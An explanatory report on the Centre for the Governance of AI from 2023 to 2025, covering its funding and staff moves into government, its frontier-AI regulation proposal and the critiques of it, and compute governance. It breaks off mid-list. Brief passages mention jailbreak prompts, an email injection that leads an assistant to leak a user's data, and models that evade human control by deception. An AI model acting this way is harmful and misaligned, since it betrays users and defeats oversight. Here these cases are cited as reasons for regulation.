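# The Centre for the Governance of AI from 2023 to 2025: frontier AI regulation, compute governance and the Bletchley and Seoul summits

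## The organisation, its move from Oxford to London, and the staff who went into government

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research organisation that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. Its researchers publish analysis and advise officials, and its fellowships train newcomers to do the same. Between 2023 and 2025 it argued mainly for rules for the most capable AI models and for governments to monitor and steer AI development through the computing power it requires.

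Governments began to act on AI in these years. In 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, the United States issued a long executive order on AI, and the European Union got its AI Act ready to pass. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) that leading institutions now felt pressure to act, were unsure what to do, and struggled to hire or train the experts they needed. GovAI bases the case for its existence on this shortage of experts.

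A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A FLOP count measures total work rather than speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second does 10^21 FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

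### From Oxford to London

GovAI grew out of a research group started at Yale in 2016 and a programme started at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded the centre in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the history on GovAI's website. Garfinkel, who had belonged to the Yale group, became acting director when GovAI relaunched as an independent organisation and has led it since.

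"Leaving Oxford" can mean several different events in this history, and they lie up to four years apart.

GovAI left the university in 2021 because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior job. The university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his position there. In its announcement, GovAI also said that independence had already appealed to it, mainly because it would mean less administration, and that most of its members worked at other institutions anyway. When it relaunched, GovAI was still working from the same building as the Future of Humanity Institute, and Dafoe stayed on as its president while heading a strategy and governance team at DeepMind.

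After it became independent of the university, GovAI had no legal body of its own, so it relied on a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes in donations for a project and handles its legal and financial administration. At the relaunch GovAI named the Centre for Effective Altruism as its temporary sponsor, and by the time of the 2023 annual report the sponsor's name was Effective Ventures. GovAI left Effective Ventures in 2024. The organisation is mostly British, but its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a parent charity incorporated in the United States, which wholly controls a non-profit company in the United Kingdom.

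The split from Effective Ventures also turned GovAI's advisory board into a formal board of directors. Dafoe left the board, as did Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs an AI programme at Cambridge, joined Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Toby Ord.

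GovAI moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London in April 2025. It said the move would give it a larger pool of recruits and bring it closer to policymakers and other civil society groups. A first fellowship in Washington, DC, followed that October.

Some ties to Oxford remained. Robert Trager, who leads GovAI's work on international governance, is also director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the university. Ord was a senior researcher there throughout his time on GovAI's board. The Oxford Martin School's page on Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher. GovAI's core research team includes some academics it does not employ, so the two organisations were never sharply separated. In November 2026 GovAI's *Team* page still included Trager, though Ord had left the board.

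### Growth and the fellowships

GovAI roughly tripled its spending in two years. The figures below come from the two annual reports already named and from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3.9m | $6.07m | $11.9m |
| Full-time staff at year's end | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Fellowship applications | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Fellows hosted | 24 | 36 | 74 or 81 |

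The last cell holds two numbers because the 2025 report gives 74 fellows in Garfinkel's foreword and 81 in the chapter on training. The higher figure is probably the better one, since it matches the 125 per cent rise from 36 fellows in 2024 that the same chapter reports. The staff counts include researchers on one-year visiting posts. Some of the extra money went on facilities, which rose from about a tenth of spending in 2024 (roughly $0.6m) to about a fifth in 2025 (roughly $2.4m), partly because of the one-off cost of fitting out the London office.

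During the three-month fellowships, each fellow carries out a supervised research project, attends seminars and question sessions with experts, and meets people in the field. GovAI also takes on Research Scholars for a year, with 14 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Fellowship applications rose about 27-fold between 2023 and 2025 while places little more than tripled, so the number of applications per place rose from 28 to about 220. Apart from any effect of its research, GovAI has a real influence on who enters a small profession through its choice of fellows and scholars.

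The effect of the training itself is harder to know. About 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, according to GovAI's data. In a 2024 survey, the average respondent guessed that the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and raised their impact by half. But respondents were judging a programme that had selected them, and GovAI had no comparison group of applicants who narrowly missed selection, some of whom would surely have found such jobs without the fellowship.

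### Staff in government

People have moved from GovAI into government by several routes, and the route matters for any claim about GovAI's influence. A secondee to a ministry normally returns, so GovAI has a current colleague in the ministry during the posting. A researcher who resigns to become an official works only for the government. A former fellow may have spent only three months at GovAI.

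The earliest secondment recorded in this period's reports began in 2022, when Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, went to the UK Cabinet Office as a senior policy specialist. He later served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In 2023, as the UK government prepared its summit and set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI), GovAI sent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy. GovAI described their job as adding "implementation capacity", so they were to help carry out the work as well as advise on it. In 2024 staff went to both DSIT and AISI, and two more went to support the Strategic Foresight Unit of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. GovAI increased the number of secondees again in 2025.

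GovAI's annual reports contain little else on the subject. They don't name the DSIT and AISI secondees or state how many there were, what they worked on or who paid them. The closest match to a named secondee is Ben Clifford, a Research Scholar. According to his biography, he worked with the UK government on the summit and on AISI, and managed the project behind the international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chaired. GovAI does not call this a secondment. It is good evidence that GovAI people were involved in this work in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't show which decisions would have gone differently without them.

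Fewer people moved into government permanently. GovAI reports that Research Scholars moved to the EU's AI Office in 2024 and to AISI in 2025. Others went to the British think tanks Demos and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and to Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

The most senior official with a GovAI past is Jade Leung, who became the British Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2025. She helped to found GovAI and lead it as head of research and partnerships when it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung* profile. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023 (Tech.eu, *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). According to BusinessCloud, she started there as an adviser on governance and policy, became governance lead in June 2022, and joined AISI as chief technology officer in October 2023. The government announced her appointment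 as adviser on 15 August 2025 in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She kept her AISI post and split her time between the institute and Number 10. She took over from Matt Clifford and reported directly to the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, and the science secretary, Peter Kyle (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025).

Jade Leung did not move directly from GovAI to government. She went to OpenAI in the year GovAI left the university, and from there into government about two years later. GovAI listed her as an affiliate at its relaunch and still did so in November 2026, when she was advising the Prime Minister. In November 2025 she and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, both spoke at an event at GovAI's London office on the two years since the Bletchley summit.

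Former fellows went to the widest range of government bodies. GovAI reports that fellows from its 2023 and 2025 cohorts went to AISI, and that 2024 graduates went to DSIT, the EU AI Office and the US Department of Commerce. Garfinkel also listed the US Senate as a destination for 2025. Almost all the people recorded as moving into the US government were former fellows. In its reports, GovAI gives their destinations but not their names, and identifies no staff member who took a US government post. GovAI itself advised Washington from outside during these years. It submitted comments to the Department of Commerce on semiconductor export controls and joined a consortium at the US standards institute in January 2024. Anton Korinek, the University of Virginia economist who led its work on the economics of AI, made a statement to a Senate forum. GovAI acknowledged that it had spent comparatively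 little time on American policymakers in 2024.

People also moved from government to GovAI, where they could specialise between government jobs or after leaving government. John Lidiard joined as a Research Scholar after working as a senior policy adviser in the UK government, where he had supported AISI's tests of whether people could misuse AI models, according to GovAI's *John Lidiard* profile. Oliver Ritchie had advised ministers at the Treasury, and Claire Dennis had been an American diplomat.

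GovAI's 2023 report lists three notable departures, none of them to government. Lennart Heim, who had risen from fellow to leading researcher on compute in about two years, left for RAND, the American research organisation, but stayed on as an adjunct fellow. The other two, Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke, joined Anthropic, which makes Claude and would be regulated under GovAI's proposals. Le Roux, part of the founding team of the independent GovAI, became chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Bluemke had built up GovAI's fellowships.

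### One funder and its network

In the autumn of 2023 journalists began to ask whether these moves had a common source. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published that October, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophe from AI. Much of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Three senators who led on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

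In Politico's reporting, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that advisers with these interests would draw Congress's attention away from present dangers, such as bias and misinformation, and towards speculative ones. She also thought that a licensing regime for advanced AI would entrench the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought it was a conflict of interest for people funded by Open Philanthropy, which had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, to help write AI law.

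Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden precisely the rich companies that build them. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. His account is in some tension with an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, found by Politico, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed "ideological diversity". Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, called the influence covert, but this charge is weaker because Politico had taken several of the placements from Horizon's own website.

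The network soon lost its advantage. A later Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a campaign against strict rules for advanced models, led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia and the investors Andreessen Horowitz among the newcomers. Criticism of the network's donors also changed. In 2023 the fear was that they were helping the leading AI companies. More recently, Nathan Leamer of the group Build American AI told the New York Post, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, that the same donors' "doomerism" would make America fall behind in AI.

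Politico had one sentence on Britain, which said that researchers with ties to effective altruism now largely dominated the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) tried to supply the detail. It traced effective-altruist funding and friendships among members of the taskforce, the DSIT body from which AISI grew, and their links to Google and OpenAI. The taskforce had said its appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but DSIT did not answer when the journalists asked what that meant in practice. The article does not mention GovAI.

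In its 2023 report, GovAI called Open Philanthropy its largest funder to date and expected a new grant from it to cover most of its expenses for the next two years. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, sat on GovAI's advisory board until 2024. Zwetsloot had been a GovAI affiliate at the relaunch. Toner, who sat on the advisory board and then on the board of directors, worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. RAND had received more than $15m from Open Philanthropy in the months before Heim moved there. Anyone who finds the Washington network troubling has the same reason to worry about GovAI's secondments, and perhaps a better one, because a secondee keeps a tie to their employer, and a Horizon fellow's host office might never notice a tie of that kind.

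There is little evidence on whether the people GovAI supplied were like-minded. Its research centres on security threats from general-purpose AI, so its fellows will have spent more time on those than on, say, algorithmic discrimination. But fellows have also gone to the AI Now Institute, a think tank known for criticising the big AI companies. No public record shows GovAI choosing applicants by their opinions.

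GovAI had already faced a version of the conflict-of-interest question in 2021, when a reader of its announcement asked how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could do honest work on regulating AI companies. GovAI replied that its policy work had seldom taken a side on whether there should be more or less regulation, that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the decision concerned, and that no single sector would hold a majority on the board. It later published a conflict-of-interest policy. It also stated that it took no money from private companies and would refuse any donation that it believed might compromise its independence. The same reader pointed out that the people judging whether a donation was compromising would also be the ones who needed the money.

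These rules deal with corporate influence reasonably well on paper, although Dafoe remained president of the advisory board throughout 2023 while directing DeepMind's work on frontier safety and governance. They do not address GovAI's dependence on one foundation. GovAI has said that it wants more donors. In its 2023 report it expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, and in its 2024 report it expected to hire one in 2025. The new operations staff listed in the 2025 report include a general counsel, an office manager and two hiring specialists, but no fundraiser. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is listed first among that year's funders, ahead of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. GovAI did not publish how much each gave.

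## The 2023 argument for regulating frontier AI models

GovAI's researchers set out their main case for regulation in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that governments should set and enforce safety rules for the most capable AI models, and that the rules should start to apply while a company is still developing a model.

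Only four of the paper's 24 authors gave GovAI as an affiliation, though they included both corresponding authors, Markus Anderljung and Anton Korinek. Seven listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and most of the others worked at universities or think tanks. Jade Leung, one of the six lead authors, was then at OpenAI and later became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not mean that a person or their employer endorses every claim.

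### What counts as a frontier AI model

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They mean risks of significant physical harm, or of worldwide disruption to functions that society depends on, through misuse or accident. Their examples are a model that lets a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, one that spreads persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, one that can hack on a catastrophic scale, and one that evades human control by deception. They count a capability as dangerous only if it adds to the danger, so explaining how to make a certain weapon does not count if anyone can already look it up.

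The definition says "could" because a developer has to take many of the precautions before anyone knows what the model can do. In mid-2023 the authors did not think any model in use had such capabilities, but they thought it prudent to assume the next generation might.

The definition leaves out some dangerous software. Researchers once had a drug-discovery program search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The program is not a frontier AI model because it does only one thing. Its makers can foresee the harm, so Anderljung and colleagues would leave it to narrower laws. But a general language model that someone could fine-tune (train further on specialised data) to design the same poisons counts as a frontier model, even if its developer never considered that use.

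The paper acknowledges that this is too vague for a statute. Some of its authors would have preferred to cover any model that exceeds existing capabilities, so that a regulator would not have to judge the danger first. An appendix suggests a possible cut-off of 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a working test involves value judgements and may sometimes be technically impossible.

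### The premises and the evidence for them

The argument has five premises:

1. A foundation model can have dangerous capabilities that its developer did not predict and has not noticed.
2. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse.
3. Capabilities spread quickly from the company that first built them.
4. Rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power stations, therefore come too late or miss the people who would do the harm.
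5. Companies will not protect the public well enough if governments leave them to regulate themselves.

If all five hold, governments need to deal with developers directly, and early.

The first premise was the most disputed on technical grounds. A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but its skill at a specific task can stay near zero and then shoot up. Researchers had seen this with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues had argued earlier in 2023 that these jumps are a mirage created by the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a test requires ten correct digits in a row and gives no credit for nine. The score can then seem to jump even though the model is improving steadily at each digit. A model that gets each digit right half the time will pass about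 once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per digit it will pass 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it will pass 60 per cent of the time.

Anderljung and colleagues replied that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. A smoother measure may exist, but nobody knows beforehand which one will predict the result. A wrong answer in arithmetic might be "less wrong" because the number is closer to the truth or because the model made only one mistaken step, and the two measures give different forecasts. This reply is good enough for their purpose, because a regulator needs to know whether developers can predict a dangerous skill, and a curve that looks smooth only in hindsight doesn't help with that. The premise also has support from outside this dispute, since people kept finding new abilities in models after release by connecting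 them to tools such as search engines or telling them to reason step by step.

Few people disputed that misuse is hard to prevent. Users had repeatedly found prompts that got around a model's safety training. An attacker could also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it would send out the user's private data.

The paper gives several examples of AI capabilities spreading. In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on public websites. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, about seven months later but did not announce it for another year. Other researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

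LLaMA is the most worrying of these cases because it shows that a company can lose control of a model almost at once, and whoever has the weights can run the model for far less than it cost to train. Gopher is weaker evidence, because another rich laboratory catching up does not give criminals access to a model. The authors warn that their cases are not necessarily typical.

The rapid spread of AI capabilities makes the problem more urgent but also makes regulation less effective. Anderljung and colleagues write that other developers commonly match or beat a new result within one to two years, even when the first company keeps its model closed. A regulator that holds back a closed model may therefore gain only a year or two before a comparable one appears, possibly an open model from a company it can't regulate. By the paper's own test, a closed model adds little danger once an open model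 can do the same thing.

The paper discusses self-regulation least. It describes voluntary standards as useful groundwork but "likely" insufficient, and gives little argument for that judgment. GovAI's Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing reason a year later in *From Principles to Rules*, where they listed among their assumptions that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

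### Howard's case for regulating use

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning education group fast.ai, had given feedback on the paper, and he published a long attack on it the same month. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) agreed that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, any more than they can a pen or a computer. He therefore argued that governments should regulate how people use models, not how they are developed.

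Howard argued that if the law required the model itself to be safe, a developer could comply only by keeping it private and offering the public a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company would still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, they would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to restrain them. Everyone shut out would have a strong motive to steal a model or train their own, and stopping them would require surveillance of the world's computers. He thought wide access was safer because most people would use powerful models to create and to protect. He also wanted disclosure, and in some cases safety checks, when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

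Anderljung and colleagues had already listed the centralisation of power among the risks of their plan. They called open release potentially "an important public good" and wanted to hold back only models that might be dangerous, as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the company has fixed it. Howard claimed that a model cannot do harm until someone uses it, but their paper notes that thieves can take a model before release and that its developer can use it internally. Howard had a point about sector rules, though, because Anderljung and colleagues wrote that these will "likely" leave some severe risks unaddressed without estimating how much danger would remain if governments protected the obvious targets, such as chemical laboratories and DNA printers.

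The disagreement depends largely on whether a powerful model helps attackers or defenders more. Howard's openness is the safer policy if thousands of security experts with the model can fix software faster than a few criminals can break it, but not if one person with the model can start an epidemic before anyone has a vaccine. The paper lists the balance between attackers and defenders as an open question, and the answer could well be different for hacking and for biology.

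### What the paper proposed

The proposed regime has three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards that involves academics and consumer representatives as well as companies. The second is giving regulators visibility into what developers are doing, through mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is compliance, with options ranging from voluntary certificates to fines by a supervisory authority to licences.

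The initial standards would require a developer to:

- assess the model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people can control it
- have outside experts examine it
- decide whether and how to release it according to the assessed risk
- keep monitoring it after release, and reassess it when new information comes in

Under the release rule, a developer could release a chatbot with a schoolchild's knowledge of biology without special restrictions. An assistant that could help make vaccines, but also predict which pathogens would escape them, would need strong safeguards. If an assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

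The paper is more cautious about licensing than its critics suggest. It would reserve licences for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate, and it says that licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome. Governments would first need workable standards, tests to back them up and officials who understand the technology. A licence to deploy a model would resemble drug approval. A licence to develop one, which the paper says might also be needed because models could be stolen, would resemble the American permits for experimental aircraft. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short summary on GovAI's website, is similarly tentative, saying that the right regime "may even include licensing requirements".

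### The case against licensing

In May 2023, two months before the GovAI paper came out, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to such calls in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, pointed out that malicious developers would not apply for a licence, so governments would have to monitor data centres. Monitoring gets harder as training gets cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every fifteen months. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, cost less than $1m to train.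 They concluded that licensing would delay such developers by a few years at most. It would also leave a handful of companies supplying everyone, so one security flaw could expose thousands of apps, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected by every other employer's because they all used the same model.

These complaints are in some tension, because a scheme too weak to stop anyone can hardly give a few firms a monopoly. Both can be true if law-abiding companies obey and the rest don't, which is plausible, and the whole burden would then fall on the more careful developers. The point about falling costs is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues accept that if millions of people could afford to build such models, governments might do better to regulate use and strengthen defences. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how useful it would be to gain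 a few years, which depends on whether anyone uses them to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor also saw the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. The paper concedes this danger, since regulators would depend on the companies' expertise. It suggests hiring independent experts, rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before they work for a company they have regulated. A post by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank of lead author Jess Whittlestone, similarly argued that some licensing would probably be necessary but should come with competition rules and legal liability.

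Howard emphasised the authors' links to OpenAI and Google. Those companies could afford a licence more easily than a start-up could. This is a good reason for outsiders to write the conditions of any licence, though it doesn't make any of the premises false.

Scholars later found more practical difficulties. Carpenter (2024) found that a simple version of the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medicines would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the US Constitution does not rule out licensing, but the licensing agency would need proper legal authority, and the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.

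### How GovAI's researchers revised the proposal

The 2023 paper did not settle who would know enough to write the standards. Schuett and colleagues, four of them from GovAI, took up this problem in 2024 by comparing rules with principles. A rule specifies exactly what a developer must do, such as test a model by a set protocol, while a principle states an aim, such as that systems should be safe and secure. Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

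The authors recommended that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies apply them, build up expertise urgently, and add more rules over time. They assumed that companies are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators, though short of expertise, can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. This is a realistic view of a new regulator, but it lets the industry propose every safety practice first. The concern about regulatory capture then applies to how regulators judge compliance rather than how they write rules.

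Another gap concerned people who modify models. A company may train its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, and a customer may then undo that training. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, considered whether the law should bind these "downstream" developers, who are numerous and often small. They preferred to start with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developer, who might, for example, have to block fine-tuning that uses more than a tenth of the original training compute. They recommended that governments regulate downstream developers directly only if those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They conceded that many of the duties on original developers would be impractical for open models, since nobody can monitor or cut off a copy on someone else's computer. This is a serious weakness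 when an open model is highly capable.

Peter Wills went furthest, arguing in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) that frontier AI needs supervision, which he would use only where no other kind of regulation works. His model is bank supervision, in which officials read internal documents, interview staff and demand changes at their own discretion. A shorter version, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposed forbidding companies to train models above a compute threshold unless they accept supervision. Supervisors would begin by spreading good practice and could later delay a release. The proposal also brought back licensing, but the licence would apply to the company and supervisors would revoke it only in extreme cases. Wills acknowledged that supervisors might defer to companies that pay far higher salaries, and might use their discretion arbitrarily.

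The idea of regulating companies also had supporters outside GovAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the Trump White House's science office.

### What governments enacted

The European Union, California and New York later adopted the less drastic parts of the scheme, but none of them introduced licensing for frontier models.

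The EU's AI Act, passed in May 2024, comes closest to the 2023 proposal. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for certain users. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The European Commission can fine developers that don't comply, but developers don't need its permission to train or release a model. A Code of Practice, dated 10 July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. By August 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it and Meta had declined, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*.

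Anderljung's role as a vice-chair in drafting the Code is the most direct link between the paper's authors and binding rules. GovAI says the section he worked on sets out how developers of models with systemic risk could meet their duties in practice. Legislators had already settled those duties, so his influence was on the detail. GovAI also reports that the paper was cited in testimony to both houses of Congress and in the interim international report on AI safety. These citations are evidence that people in policy read the paper, but they don't show that it changed a law.

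The US federal government adopted part of the visibility block and then dropped it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting requirements for systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. President Trump rescinded the order in early 2025, removing what *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls the country's main framework for regulating frontier AI.

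California and New York passed their own laws instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires companies to publish their safety protocols, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Both states can fine companies that break the rules. These laws put most of the paper's visibility block into effect, but they largely leave each company to write its own safety standards. Of the paper's four initial standards, California's law does least to implement outside scrutiny. Developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors but don't have to hire any.

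Britain, where GovAI is based and had lent staff to the government, has moved more slowly. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, and in March 2025 Williams and colleagues still expected a bill. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* raised the hope of a "London Effect", in which a British law would influence developers abroad. The government had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. In a history of British AI policy published that year, GovAI's researchers proposed a new regulator for advanced AI development, which would work from flexible principles as Schuett and colleagues had recommended.

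## Governing AI through computing power

A law that applies only to frontier AI models is of little use unless the regulator can find out who is training them. GovAI's second main argument in this period was that governments could find out by monitoring compute. Compute governance means using chips, data centres and cloud services to observe, steer or restrict AI development.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), published in February 2024, was the fullest statement of the argument. It had 19 authors, and the three corresponding authors came from OpenAI, GovAI and Cambridge. Governments had already begun to use compute to govern AI. The United States, for example, had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The paper examined what else governments could do with compute and what might go wrong.

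### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues give four properties that set compute apart from the other things a developer needs.

Large-scale compute is detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, usually in one data centre with its own large power supply and cooling system. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the computers inside are training an AI model or hosting websites.

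Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. Datasets and algorithms are harder to restrict, because anyone who has downloaded one can copy it for almost nothing. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Compute is also quantifiable. A regulator can count chips and multiply the number by their speed, but has no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

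Finally, a few companies control the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centres. This concentration is the property most likely to change, since export controls give China a strong reason to build a supply chain of its own.

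These properties matter because compute is important to AI. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the amount a dollar could buy took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by spending more, which left few of them at the frontier.

### A training run in numbers

A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

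Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A training-compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies to a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. This model is well above that threshold but below the 10^26 FLOP at which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report to the government.

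Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at its peak. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one performs 400 trillion, or about 40 per cent of the peak. Ten thousand chips would then perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and take nine million seconds, or 104 days, to train the model. At the price of $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues use, training would cost about $140m. A thousand chips would take almost three years.

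The chips and their servers would draw about 13 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre, so electricity use alone wouldn't expose the developer. But the cloud company would see from its billing records that a customer had rented 10,000 chips for three and a half months, even if the customer hid what the model was for.

### What governments could do with it

In the paper's terms, compute supports three governance capacities. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, allocation is influencing who gets to build what and when, and enforcement is preventing or punishing rule violations.

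Governments could improve visibility by setting up an international register of AI chips. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors would check the register for missing chips. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to remove, and nobody had yet settled how to add one cheaply.

Allocation can be as mild as giving university researchers time on a public supercomputer. At the other extreme, the paper describes a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips and release them at a rate they thought society could cope with. In the paper's example, the reserve might fill only half of each order and hold back the rest for at least six months. This would raise prices, and the stored chips would lose value as better ones came out. The reserve would also give the officials in charge unusual power over a whole industry.

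Manufacturers could build an enforcement mechanism into chips by letting each chip communicate at full speed with a fixed group of others and only slowly with any chip outside the group. Buyers could still use small clusters but could not efficiently join them into one large enough for a frontier model. The authors call such technical enforcement "highly speculative" and warn that any addition to a chip may create new security flaws.

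The paper does not recommend these mechanisms as a package. Its authors write that they differ significantly over which of them, "if any, would be desirable", and that the details of design could decide whether a policy does more good than harm. The paper is therefore not a GovAI endorsement of a compute reserve or of chips with built-in limits. The authors did agree that governments can govern compute, and that regulating only the use of AI would not prevent the most severe harms.

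### What cloud companies would report

Most AI developers rent their chips, so cloud companies already know who is using large amounts of compute. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government use this knowledge. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious activity, and the paper adapts the same duty to cloud companies:

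1. The government sets a threshold, at first around the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, and reviews it regularly.
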